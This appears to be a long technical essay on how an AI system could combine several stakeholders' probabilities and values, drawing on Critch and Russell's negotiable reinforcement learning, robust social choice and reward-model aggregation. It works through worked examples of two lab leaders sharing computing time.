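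People know more about some subjects than others, which is a reason to vary their weights by subject, but linear pooling doesn't allow this. Suppose Ana puts the probabilities of the chips arriving early, on schedule and late at 60%, 20% and 20%, and Ben puts them at 20%, 20% and 60%. If the group uses Ana's probability for early delivery because she knows the factory, and Ben's for late delivery because he knows the port, its probabilities are 60%, 20% and 60%, which add up to 140%. Weights can vary safely only between separate questions whose answers the drafter then combines by the rules of probability. For example, the group could take Ana's probability that the chips leave the factory on schedule and Ben's probability that they get through the port in time if they do, and multiply the two.

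Someone still has to decide who the expert is, and in a group with conflicting interests this is hard to separate from deciding who should win. If Ana's value weight is three times Ben's and the group uses linear pooling, R is the better rule when her 90% gets more than half the pooling weight, and K is better when it gets less. Ana gains from R if she is right about the supplier, so she has a reason to claim expertise whether or not she has it. The leaders could agree on the pooling weights before they know which decisions will depend on them, and revise them only at fixed dates, using a record of forecasts that both can check.

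## Letting each stakeholder's own probabilities count

A group can leave its members' probabilities separate instead of merging them. Ana and Ben could agree in advance on what the system will do in every circumstance, each judging the plan by their own probabilities. This keeps the unanimity principle in full, but the group gives up a fixed utility function because the influence of each leader's values then depends on what the system observes.

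The state-dependent scores described earlier already rank options in this way. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and then *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) worked out what this means for an AI system that acts many times and learns as it goes.

### The theorem

Each principal has a model of the world, which gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another and the probability of each observation the system might make. Each also has a utility for every sequence of states. The two principals can disagree about all of this, but their models must have the same actions, observations and number of time steps, so that any policy can be evaluated in both. The principals choose one policy before the system starts, and the system remembers everything it sees and does. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal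 without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own model.

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are initial weights w₁ and w₂, zero or positive and adding up to 1, such that the system always picks the action a that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁(a) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(a).

Here o is everything the system has observed so far, and P₁(o) is the probability the first principal's model gave to those observations, given the system's actions. E₁(a) is the utility that this principal, after updating on the observations, expects from action a if the system follows the policy afterwards. Each additional principal adds a term to the sum.

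If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and drop out. The weights then stay fixed, and the formula becomes Harsanyi's weighted sum. If Ana has all the weight and Ben has none, the system might waste time that is useless to her but valuable to him, so the theorem holds only in the weaker sense that Critch uses, in which a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both.

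The proof begins by letting the system randomise between policies at the start. The pairs of expected utilities that the two principals can reach then form a convex polygon. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂ for some pair of weights.

An imaginary coin lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Ana believes and only her utility counts, and if it lands tails, the world works as Ben believes and only his utility counts. Someone tosses the coin once, before the system starts, and the system never sees the result. A policy's expected utility in this problem is w₁EU₁ + w₂EU₂, so the Pareto-optimal policies are the best policies for a single decision maker facing the coin. After any history, such a decision maker should take the best action given what it has observed. By Bayes' rule, the odds of heads are now w₁P₁(o) to w₂P₂(o), which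 gives the formula.

A developer can therefore use ordinary planning methods for a single decision maker. The imaginary coin also links facts to values, since the system acts as if whoever is right about the chips is also right about who should get the computing time. Critch admits that many people would call this a category mistake, but he suggests that a person who acted roughly in this way might feel they were answering a moral question by observing the world.

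### The cake and the cluster

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split would give each 20.

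A robot that looked at the cake and then maximised a sum with fixed weights could not carry out this policy. It would give Alice everything only if her weight were at least two thirds, and Bob everything only if her weight were at most one third. Between those weights, it would always split the cake. At exactly one third, it could either split the cake or give it all to Bob, and could let the colour decide which, but Alice would never expect more than 20.

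In the cluster example, Ana thought there was an 80% chance that the chips would arrive on time, and Ben thought there was a 20% chance. If they do arrive on time, the equal initial weights become 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. "All to Ana" then scores 8, the split scores 6 and "all to Ben" scores 2, so Ana's team gets the time. If the chips are late, the weights are reversed and Ben's team gets it, so the system follows rule R. If better scheduling raised the value of the split above 8 for each leader, the system would always split the time. Both leaders would also start to prefer rule K at that point.

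Other initial weights lead to other policies:

| Ana's initial weight | If chips are on time | If chips are late | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | All to Ben | All to Ben | 0 | 10 |
| 14% to 27% | Split | All to Ben | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| 27% to 73% | All to Ana | All to Ben | 8 | 8 |
| 73% to 86% | All to Ana | Split | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| Above 86% | All to Ana | All to Ana | 10 | 0 |

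No weights lead to rule K, because both leaders prefer R to it. The theorem also doesn't determine which row to choose. As Critch points out, a policy that ignores one side completely can be Pareto-optimal, so the principals still have to bargain over the weights. Neither will accept less than they could get without an agreement. If Ben could secure 5 by refusing to share, for example, he would reject the last two rows.

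News that arrives in stages leads to the same final weights as news that arrives all at once. Suppose the supplier's tracking page shows a dispatch 80% of the time when the chips will be on time and 20% of the time when they won't. Ana gives the dispatch a probability of 68% and Ben gives it 32%, so these become the new weights when it appears. Ana then raises her probability that the chips will be on time to 94%, and Ben raises his to 50%. If the chips do arrive on time, multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.16, which is again four to one. Because the system keeps a running record of the weights, it avoids the earlier problem of adding up the leaders' utilities afresh after the delivery and abandoning the rule they chose.

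However, the running weights also affect decisions that have nothing to do with the chips. If the leaders value tonight's computing time in the same way, then after the dispatch notice "all to Ana" scores 6.8 for tonight and the split scores 6, so Ana's team gets the whole night because of that notice. Critch and Russell compare this effect to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year doesn't affect anyone's other plans, but it determines who gets paid.

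### A small experiment and some later work

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple system of this kind, which moved around a grid containing two kinds of goal. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of taking it to a neighbouring square it had not chosen.

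When every move succeeded, the system first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The first principal considered each success certain and the second considered it 80% likely, so each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1.25, and eight multiplied it by about six. The researchers then put the same system in a world where moves could fail. The first move failed, which the first principal had considered impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the system headed for goal 2.

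This demonstrated the theorem in a tiny world but did not test whether real people would accept such a system. The NeurIPS reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) asked for more varied experiments. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that individual researchers had shown interest but that there had not been much follow-up work.

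Some later papers study a related problem, in which principals discount the future at different rates. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describe two hotel owners who each earn $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each loses $1 million that year and earns $6 million a year afterwards. Alice values a dollar next year at two thirds of a dollar today, and Bob values it at one third. Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but the plan with the highest total value today is to wait two years and then expand.

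Here too, the system has to remember how the weights have changed. Each year of delay costs Alice about $0.67 million and earns Bob about $1.67 million, so expanding is best once her weight is at least 2.5 times his. Because she discounts the future less, her weight relative to his doubles every year, and after two years it is four times his. A system that reset the weights to equal each year would put off the expansion forever.

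Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes the same trap for someone who plans every day to play today and work from tomorrow. He proves that a system cannot serve such objectives consistently if its rewards depend only on the current situation and action. He also proposes a way to keep the necessary record with one extra parameter per objective.

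### Should good forecasters get their way?

Under the theorem's policy, a principal who predicts well gains influence over the system's goals as well as its beliefs. Ben's experiments, for example, count for less because he misjudged a supplier. The averaging formula that makes a group follow Bayes' rule shifts the weights in the same way, but its weights apply only to opinions about facts.

Small differences in accuracy can have large effects. Suppose Ana thinks each delivery has an 80% chance of being on time and Ben thinks each has a 70% chance. If 16 of the first 20 are on time, their initially equal weights become 63% for Ana and 37% for Ben. "All to Ana" then scores higher than the split, so her team gets all the spare time. Yet even if Ben's 70% is correct, there is about a 24% chance that at least 16 of 20 deliveries will be on time.

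A principal can limit this risk by having a model that learns. If Ben thought at the start that 70% and 80% were equally likely to be the right figure, he would give any series of deliveries at least half the probability that Ana gives it, so his weight could never fall below one third. That would protect him in decisions where a third of the weight can affect the outcome, though in this example Ana gets everything once her weight passes 60%.

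Critch told Filan that he doesn't regard the result as a recommendation. He sees a conflict between cooperation and fairness, because a plan may attract both sides at the outset by exploiting their false beliefs. He worries most that somebody will simply apply the formula and that people whose beliefs turn out to be wrong will be "really screwed over". Filan replied that people with different beliefs already trade in stable institutions such as the stock market. Critch answered that the stock market also gives a lot of resources to whoever predicts it best, and cited the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that not everyone accepts this. One NeurIPS reviewer similarly doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer one.

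The best reply is that if a policy shifts the weights in any other way, both principals would welcome some change to it at the start. Protecting Ben from his own forecast means overruling both him and Ana, and the argument for doing that is the one discussed earlier against honouring bets.

Another reviewer argued that rewarding accuracy is beneficial because it gives principals a reason to provide models that match reality, so they would not cheat. The cluster example is a counterexample. Suppose Ben honestly reports 20%, and Ana reports 45% although she believes 80%. If the chips are on time, her weight rises to 69% and her team gets everything. If they are late, Ben's weight rises only to 59%, just short of the 60% he needs, so the teams split the time. Ana expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, more than the 8 she would expect if she reported honestly.

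Ben can do the same by reporting 55%. If both lie, neither weight passes 55% and the system always splits the time, so each expects 6. If only Ben lies, Ana expects 4.8. Each does better by lying, whichever of these two reports the other makes. Oddly, if both lied they would end up with rule K, which has the higher total. Critch lists honest reporting as a problem his framework leaves unsolved, and Bahel and Sprumont's theorem suggests that no rule that respects unanimity can solve it without a dictator.

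### When the loser wants to leave

If the chips arrive on time, rule R gives Ben's team nothing. Ben agreed to the rule because he thought on-time delivery was unlikely, but once it has happened he may no longer feel bound by the agreement. Critch and Russell note that such agreements help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

At each step in their grid world, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations to estimate how much reward the losing principal would still expect, according to that principal's own model. The second principal's expectations stayed high until the system turned towards goal 1, and then fell sharply. The first principal's expectations collapsed at the first failed move. The researchers point out that people in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

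If both principals can foresee a withdrawal, they can agree on a smaller bet. Suppose that either leader can pull out after the delivery and secure a utility of 4 with their own share of the machines. The system could split the time on two nights in three and give the winner's team every third night. If the utilities average out over the nights, the loser gets 4 and the winner gets about 7.3, so each leader expects about 6.7 beforehand. This is less than the 8 they expect from R but more than the 6 they expect from always splitting the time. If pulling out were worth 6, the loser of any such bet would do better by pulling out.

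The full bet needs a way to hold the loser to the agreement. The leaders could give the system control of the machines for a fixed term, or each could leave a deposit that they would lose by withdrawing. Such measures seem manageable for two teams in one laboratory but are much harder to arrange for two countries, which have no authority above them to keep the deposit.

As long as both weights are positive, the policy remains Pareto-optimal by the principals' updated beliefs, so they would never both welcome a change. After a punctual delivery, Ben would like to return to an even split, but Ana would refuse. Real principals may still reopen the agreement for other reasons. The forum post *conservative agency with multiple stakeholders* observes that they often get later chances to trade and renegotiate as they gain resources or change their minds about what they want.

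### A lower total, and when it may be worth accepting

In the cake example, the bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while an even split would produce 40. Rule R likewise produces 10 instead of 12. With equal value weights, the group therefore does worse under any probability that Ana and Ben could share. Pitis similarly objects that the agreement is bad for the group when the system has better information than its principals, and suggests working to unify the principals' probabilities instead.

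If both principals trust the system's forecasts, they can solve the problem simply by updating on a forecast before they choose the policy. If they both accept that the chips have a 95% chance of being on time, they no longer have anything to bet on. The difficulty remains when they disagree about how reliable the forecasts are.

Critch himself defends the bet as a way to make a race to build AI less likely. He worries that countries that can't agree on a shared AI system will rush to build rival ones, with less time to make them safe. They are more likely to agree on a plan that looks better to both sides.

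Whether this justifies the lower total depends on why the principals would refuse an even split. Suppose that, without an agreement, the head of the laboratory will give all the time to whichever leader argues better. Each leader is 80% sure of winning, and preparing the case leaves each of them worse off by 1. Both expect 7 from the dispute, so they refuse K, which offers 6, but accept R, from which they expect 8. The dispute would in fact produce a total of 8, while R produces 10. The bet therefore uses the leaders' overconfidence to avoid a dispute that would waste even more. A race between countries that each expect to win may resemble this case.

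Now suppose each leader could instead rent machines certain to be worth 7. Both would again refuse K and accept R, but they would give up a total of 14 to get a total of 10. A drafter should therefore find out whether the leaders' alternatives to sharing depend on the same disputed forecasts. If they don't, both leaders may agree to share because of a bet and end up worse off on average than if they hadn't shared.

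### Disagreements that survive discussion

The theorem applies to principals whose beliefs are common knowledge and who still don't want to change them. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. Ana and Ben meet it if they interpret the supplier's messages in opposite ways, but not if their estimates rest on reports they haven't yet shared.

Critch's views about real disagreements make the assumption look even more demanding. When Filan asked whether persistent disagreement is irrational, as Aumann's theorem might suggest, Critch replied that people differ in their genes, cultures and education and so don't start from the same beliefs. But he also doubted that people who disagree usually understand what they disagree about. Two people arguing about privacy from AI systems might conclude that they disagree about whether users will be distressed, without noticing that they mean different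 things by "distressed". In his experience, longer conversations always uncover a confusion or a difference in information. If so, few disagreements will satisfy the assumption when the principals sign the agreement.

The condition also matters for fairness. Somebody who loses a bet because the other side withheld evidence has a legitimate complaint that they wouldn't have if they had seen all the evidence and taken the risk knowingly. Critch gives the example of a podcast guest who assumes that the recording software protects his privacy, while the host knows that it doesn't. Both are happy to go ahead, and the guest ends up worse off because he didn't know. Critch hopes that people will design ways for the institutions that govern powerful AI systems to share information with each other. In his 2017 paper, he suggests that principals could trade for information. Ana might accept a lower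 initial weight in return for Ben's evidence, if she expected that evidence to improve the policy enough. Such trades would give people with private information a reason to reveal it, but also a reason to exaggerate what they know.

Even after full disclosure, the drafter needs a precise probability from each principal for everything the system might observe. One NeurIPS reviewer considered this impractical, and another pointed to planning methods for people who can give only imprecise probabilities. Ben may be able to say only that the chance of the chips arriving on time is between 10% and 30%, but the running weights depend on which figure he picks. With equal initial weights, an on-time delivery leaves him with 11% of the influence if he said 10%, and 27% if he said 30%.

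## Working with a range of probabilities

If Ben can only say that the chance of the chips arriving on time is between 10% and 30%, the group doesn't have to make him choose a figure. Like the undecided members described earlier, it can keep a set of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if the first does better under every probability in the set. A set can also represent disagreement between people who are each sure of their figure, so Ana's 80% and Ben's 20% can become a range from 20% to 80%.

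With equal value weights, the group can still choose K over R without narrowing this range, but other choices depend on how likely the chips are to be on time. Suppose the teams could give up the split for a shared machine that needs the new chips. The machine is worth 9 to each team if the chips are on time and 2 if they are late. If q is the probability that they are on time, each team expects 2 + 7q from the machine and 6 from the split, so the machine is better only if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. Over the group's range, the machine's expected value to each team runs from 3.4 to 7.6. The group can't rank the two options because some of these values are below 6 and others are above it. Expected utility is linear in q, so the drafter only has to check the two ends of the range.

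Ana and Ben want the same thing from the machine and disagree only about the supplier. Their disagreement about the machine, unlike their agreement on R, doesn't cancel out when the group adds up their utilities.

### How wide the range can be

Under the full unanimity principle, no set can accommodate both 80% and 20%. Danan and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which applies unanimity only to choices between options whose outcomes everyone values in the same way. This means that the members' utilities for those outcomes, and for lotteries over them, can differ only in their units and zeros. The machine and the split meet this condition, but R and K don't.

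Suppose everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes in the same order. Then the group respects this restricted kind of unanimity exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, and every distribution in its set is a weighted average of distributions that members consider plausible.

The group's range can't extend to 90%, as a comparison with a roulette wheel shows. The wheel gives the machine's good outcome with an 85% chance and its bad outcome with a 15% chance. Ana and Ben both prefer the wheel to the machine, since neither thinks the chips are more than 80% likely to be on time. But at 90% the machine is better than the wheel, so a group that included this figure could not rank the wheel at least as high as the machine.

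In the earlier climate example, the European Commission can now use any figure from 10% to 60%, instead of only 40–50%. It can still use any of these figures if the French range shrinks to 10–30% and no longer overlaps the British range of 40–60%. The Commission could then use 35%, which neither government considers plausible.

The width of such a range shows how much people disagree, which may be very different from how much they know. In the earlier example of seven ships, the group's range for the probability that the chips would arrive on time would be a single figure, 75%, even though the chips were certain to be late.

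### Judgments that no member makes

The theorem limits how far the range can extend but doesn't set how much of it the group must keep, so the group could adopt 80% alone and choose the machine. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) proposes a principle that limits this freedom. If no member ranks option f at least as high as option g, the group must not do so either. The usual unanimity principle ignores members who can't decide between two options, but Kurata and Nakamura think this hesitation is also information about what those members want.

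The principle is too strong if it applies to every pair of options. Suppose Ana and Ben both consider any chance from 20% to 80% plausible. Depending on the chance, each expects between 2 and 8 from R, but each always expects exactly 6 from K. Neither ranks K at least as high as R, because each can name a plausible chance at which R would be better. Under the principle, the group must not rank K at least as high as R either. But with equal weights, K is better for the group whatever the chance is.

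Kurata and Nakamura prove that if the members' utilities are independent, the principle lets more than one person's values count only if those people all hold the same single probability. Otherwise one person dictates the group's values, even if everybody has the same range. They trace this to spurious unanimity. Ana and Ben have the same range and both doubt that K is better, but for opposite reasons, because Ana has 80% in mind and Ben has 20%.

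The principle no longer requires a dictator if it applies only to options whose outcomes everyone values in the same way. For any choice of one plausible distribution from each member, the group's set must then include some weighted average of those distributions. Suppose Ana's range is 50% to 80% and Ben's is 20% to 30%. Neither ranks the machine at least as high as the split, since it is worth only 5.5 to Ana at 50% and even less to Ben. A group that used 80% alone would choose the machine anyway. To satisfy the principle, its range must include at least one figure between 30% and 50%.

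This version also requires the group to keep every probability that all its members consider plausible. If all members have the same range and the group follows both restricted principles, the group must have that range too. Under the theorem of Danan and colleagues alone, the group could replace that shared range with a single probability.

Kurata and Nakamura argue that the same results follow from principles that allow people to value outcomes differently, provided that their agreement would survive if they used each other's probabilities. Suppose Ben valued the working machine at 8.5 instead of 9. Both leaders would still prefer the machine to a guaranteed outcome worth 3 to each of them, at any probability from 20% to 80%, so the group would have to prefer it too.

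A more serious difficulty is that the principle can rule out a complete ranking. If no member can compare the machine with the split, the group must not rank them either, even as equals. This seems right if everyone has seen the available evidence. But if Ana is undecided only because she hasn't read a report that Ben has, the group would do better to show her the report than to preserve her indecision.

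People can also be unsure of their values. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the principle to lotteries with agreed chances, where each person has several possible utility functions. For any choice of one function from each person, the group must keep some weighted sum of them. If Ana can't decide whether the split is worth 5 or 7 to her, the group has to allow for both. No dictator appears as long as there is a pair of outcomes that every one of these functions ranks in the same order. This is probably because everyone agrees about the chances, so no disagreement about chances can cancel out a disagreement about values.

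### Judging options by their worst case

The group can turn its range into a complete ranking by using the cautious rule mentioned earlier, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility. The lowest expected utility is 3.4 for the machine and 6 for the split, so the group refuses the machine.

Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, show when a group can use this rule without ignoring anybody's values. Each member has a single probability distribution, and the group has a set of them. As *Robust Social Planning* summarises their two conditions, the group must respect unanimous preferences between options that depend only on events whose chances everyone agrees on. It must also respect unanimous preferences between options that lead to the same two outcomes, if everyone ranks those outcomes in the same order. Together, these conditions are equivalent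 to averaging the members' utilities and using only weighted averages of their probabilities, so the group is never more uncertain than its members' disagreement warrants. Alon and Gayer also consider the case where the group excludes nobody's opinion, which for Ana and Ben means using the whole range.

The drawback is that the most pessimistic member can determine the result. Suppose eight more people join and agree with Ana's 80%. The average of the ten opinions is then 74%, which makes the machine worth about 7.2. But under the worst-case rule, it is still worth 3.4 because of Ben's estimate. If Ben likes the split for some other reason, he can protect it by exaggerating his doubts, and nobody can offset this by being more optimistic.

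The group can limit Ben's influence by using a narrower range, which the theorem allows. If every member's opinion must get at least 8% of the weight, Ben's weight can't exceed 28%, so the lowest probability in the range is about 63%. The machine is then worth at least 6.4, and the group accepts it. The drafter has to justify the 8%, but that may be easier than justifying an exact weight for each person.

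A worst-case rule can also lose value when the system applies it to one decision at a time. Suppose the teams can also get a second machine, which works only with the old chips and is worth 2 to each team if the new chips are on time and 9 if they are late. The system is offered one machine on each of two nights, and each time it can choose a certain outcome worth 5 instead. It uses a 20% chance that the new chips are on time to value the first machine and an 80% chance to value the second, so it values each at 3.4 and refuses both. Each team gets 10 over the two nights, but would have got 11 from both machines whether or not the chips were on time. The system can avoid this loss by applying the rule to its whole plan instead of to each night's choice, though this is harder when it has thousands of decisions to make.

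### A planner who trusts nobody's probabilities

*Robust Social Planning* considers a planner who fears that all the members' probabilities are wrong. To judge an option, the planner imagines an opponent who can choose any distribution p, including one outside the group's set Q, but pays a penalty for moving away from the set. The value of option f is the lowest value, over all p, of

EU under p of f + λ × distance from p to the nearest distribution in Q.

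The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A lower λ means the planner trusts the set less. If the set contains only Ana's 80%, the machine has an expected utility of 7.6, but the planner values it at about 6.6 when λ is 5 and at 5.0 when λ is 2. As λ grows without limit, the criterion approaches the ordinary worst-case rule.

The planner also chooses the set, from the mixtures that Danan and colleagues allow, to give the best available option the highest possible value. The paper proves that the planner ends up with a single distribution taken from one member. Removing distributions from the set can never lower an option's value, because it leaves the imagined opponent with fewer low-penalty choices, so the planner shrinks the set to a single distribution. The criterion is also convex, meaning that an average of two distributions is never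 better for the planner than the better of the two, so the planner can do no better than to pick a distribution that some member holds.

In the cluster example, under the worst-case version, a planner who uses only 80% expects 7.6 from the machine. One who uses only 50%, or the whole range, chooses the split and gets 6. The planner therefore adopts Ana's 80%, the most hopeful opinion in the group, despite having started by distrusting everyone. Most of the trouble seems to come from choosing probabilities by how good they make the options look, though the paper presents the result as a conflict between robustness and combining opinions.

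The natural remedy is to fix the set of probabilities before looking at the options. The paper's objection is that requiring the planner to use every mixture of the members' opinions adds nothing, because the planner would value each option the same using only the opinions the members actually hold. For the machine, the worst case is 3.4 whether the set is the whole range or just 20% and 80%. This objection is mild, since both leaders' figures still affect the planner's choices.

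The paper's own remedy is to return to full unanimity, which confines the planner to the overlap of the members' sets. Suppose each leader has a best estimate and also accepts any figure within a certain distance of it. If we increase this distance equally for both until their ranges just touch, they meet at a weighted average of the two estimates. For estimates of 80% and 20%, that point is 50%. For the 90% and 50% used earlier to compare pooling formulas, it is about 71.5%, between the linear pool's 70% and the geometric pool's 75%.

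People's actual ranges would share exactly one value only by luck. If the overlap is wider and the planner has to use all of it, the planner relies on different probabilities for different options. The method also gives more weight to people with narrower ranges, on the grounds that they are more confident. That may be reasonable when their confidence comes from evidence, but it rewards people for hiding their doubts.

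### Acting when the range leaves a choice open

An AI system has to do something with the cluster even if the group can't rank the machine and the split. It can begin by discarding any option that another option beats at every probability in the range. Suppose a third option is worth 7 to each team if the chips are on time and 4.5 if they are late. Neither the machine nor the split beats it at every probability in the range. But a random draw with a one-third chance of the machine and a two-thirds chance of the split is worth 7 if the chips are on time and about 4.7 if they are late, so it beats the third option at every probability from 20% to 80%.

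Danan and colleagues show more generally that if the system can also randomise between its options, every surviving option has the highest expected utility at some probability in the set. The system can therefore find the surviving options by maximising expected utility at each probability in the set.

To choose among the survivors, the system needs a further rule. Danan and colleagues prove that any transitive way of completing the ranking, if it also meets a mild continuity condition, gives each option the value

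a × its lowest expected utility + (1 − a) × its highest,

where a is a degree of caution between 0 and 1 that can vary from option to option. The worst-case rule sets a at 1 throughout. In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed using one fixed value between the extremes. The machine is worth 7.6 − 4.2a, so the system chooses it only if a is below about 0.38. Using a single probability is another special case. A 50% chance of punctual chips, for example, gives the machine the same value as a caution of 0.5.

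A critic could object that the drafter has only replaced the choice of a probability with the choice of a degree of caution, with no evidence to guide it. That is largely true for the machine. But the drafter needs the extra rule only for options that the range leaves unranked, and the rule must preserve every ranking that holds throughout the range, such as K above R. A degree of caution is also openly a decision about how to treat uncertainty, whereas stakeholders might mistake a figure of 50% for somebody's forecast.

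Choosing arbitrarily each time would be worse. A system that treats unranked options as interchangeable could swap the split for the machine, and later swap the machine for a split worth only 5.5 because of the cost of moving the equipment. The range doesn't rank the options in either swap, yet the teams end up with 5.5 instead of 6. A fixed rule for completing the ranking prevents this. So does keeping the current arrangement unless another is better at every probability in the range, although that favours whatever arrangement the system started with.

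The system can also wait for more evidence if a delay would do little harm. Suppose the supplier's tracking page shows progress that both leaders consider four times as likely if the chips will be on time as if they will be late. Updating both ends of the range by Bayes' rule moves it from 20–80% to 50–94%, so the system still can't rank the machine against the split. A second, independent report of the same strength moves the range to 80–98%. The machine is then worth at least 7.6 at every probability in that range, and the system can choose it without deciding whether Ana's or Ben's initial judgment was right.

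## Whether AI value specifications meet the same obstacle

The theorems apply to an AI value specification only if it meets their premises. It must rank every pair of uncertain options in a way that one probability distribution and one utility function can account for. It must also respect every preference that all the stakeholders share. The options must be varied enough to include bets that matter to only one person, because those bets produce a dictator.

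A system with only a few fixed options, such as one that can follow only rule R or rule K, avoids the obstacle because its options don't include such bets. But a scheduler that can draw random numbers can mix its schedules in any proportion, and a language model has an almost unlimited range of responses. For most systems, then, whether the obstacle applies depends on the other premises.

| Specification | Ranks every uncertain option? | Uses one probability? | Respects shared preferences? | R or K? |
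|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values-only objective with the system's own forecasts | Yes | Yes, the system's | No | K |
| Reward model fitted to both leaders | Yes | No | Yes, if its form is flexible enough | R |
| Written constitution | Not until a system interprets it | Depends on the interpretation | Only if it includes such a rule | Either |
| Policy agreed among principals | Yes, once they fix the initial weights | No, it keeps everyone's | Yes | R |

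None of the four meets every premise, so none of them needs a dictator, but each has a different cost.

### A values-only objective

If the drafter records only what each outcome is worth to each team and has the system use its own forecasts to maximise the expected total, the objective is an expected utility by construction. It selects K whatever the forecast, because K has the higher total in both states. Both leaders prefer R, so the objective violates unanimity.

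The case for K depends on the argument that the leaders' agreement is spurious. Better forecasting can't justify this choice, because no forecast affects it. Forecasts do matter when the choice is between the shared machine and the split. The machine is worth 9 to each team if the chips are on time and 2 if they are late, while the split is worth 6. Suppose both leaders put the chance of punctual chips at 70%, and the system puts it at 50%. The leaders expect 6.9 from the machine, but the system calculates 5.5 and keeps the split. The leaders agree on both the probability and the values here, so the system is overruling a preference that even the shared-probability principle protects.

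Each team loses 0.9 by keeping the split if the leaders are right, and 0.5 by switching to the machine if the system is right. Assuming one of the two figures is correct, the system should overrule the leaders only if its own figure is at least 64% likely to be correct.

AI forecasts on public questions are now about as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, where looking up past data helps less.

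Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison measures improving AI systems against human forecasts collected in 2024. The institute uses statistics to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

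Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions avoid this problem. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points a question, which could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

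There is less evidence about the kinds of forecast that decisions often need. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event occurs. The experts thought that AI systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show a decision's effect. If laboratories tend to buy the machine when their suppliers are doing well, purchases will be correlated with punctual deliveries even if they don't cause them.

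The chips' arrival is a short-term question whose answer doesn't depend on what the system does, so the favourable results are relevant. But Ana and Ben may know things about this supplier that aren't in any public source, so the system should show them its forecast and treat their figures as evidence before it overrules them. If it ignores their figures, its own forecasts serve as a dictator's probabilities, even though the system isn't a stakeholder.

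### A reward model fitted to both leaders

Ana and Ben each expect 2 units more from R than from K. Under the usual model of noisy choice, each picks R about 88% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores R above K by 2 units. The reward model therefore matches their shared preference without making either of them a dictator.

But the reward model's scores don't combine one probability with one utility function. If people's choices are very noisy, an option's fitted score is close to the average of the raters' expected utilities, each calculated with that rater's own probabilities. Apart from a factor of two, these averages are the same scores that failed the test. So the reward model is roughly the state-dependent ranking discussed earlier, which follows both leaders but has no probability of its own.

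The score for R depends partly on Ben's confidence that the chips will be late, and the developers can't subtract its effect once the chips arrive on time. If every comparison in the training data predates the delivery, the model has to predict how the leaders would choose now. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models always face this kind of problem, because they must generalise from sparse comparisons to new responses, prompts and people.

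Asking for new comparisons removes the obsolete beliefs, but when preferences are strong compared with the noise in people's choices, the fitted model mostly reflects how many people prefer each option, not how strongly they prefer it. With the chips on time, Ana prefers "all to Ana" to the split by 4, and Ben prefers the split by 6. Ana therefore picks "all to Ana" about 98% of the time, and Ben picks it about 0.2% of the time. Together they pick it in 49.2% of comparisons, so the fitted model scores the split only 0.03 higher, although the average of their utilities favours it by 1. If all the utilities were a tenth as large, the fitted difference would be 0.094, close to the true average of 0.1.

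Halpern and colleagues identify the Borda count as the voting rule behind such models. If developers know exactly how often people prefer each response to each of the others, and the model can give each response any score, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof uses the fact that no small change to a response's score can improve the model at its best fit. The response's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, must therefore equal its actual win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, a response with a higher actual win rate must also have a higher score.

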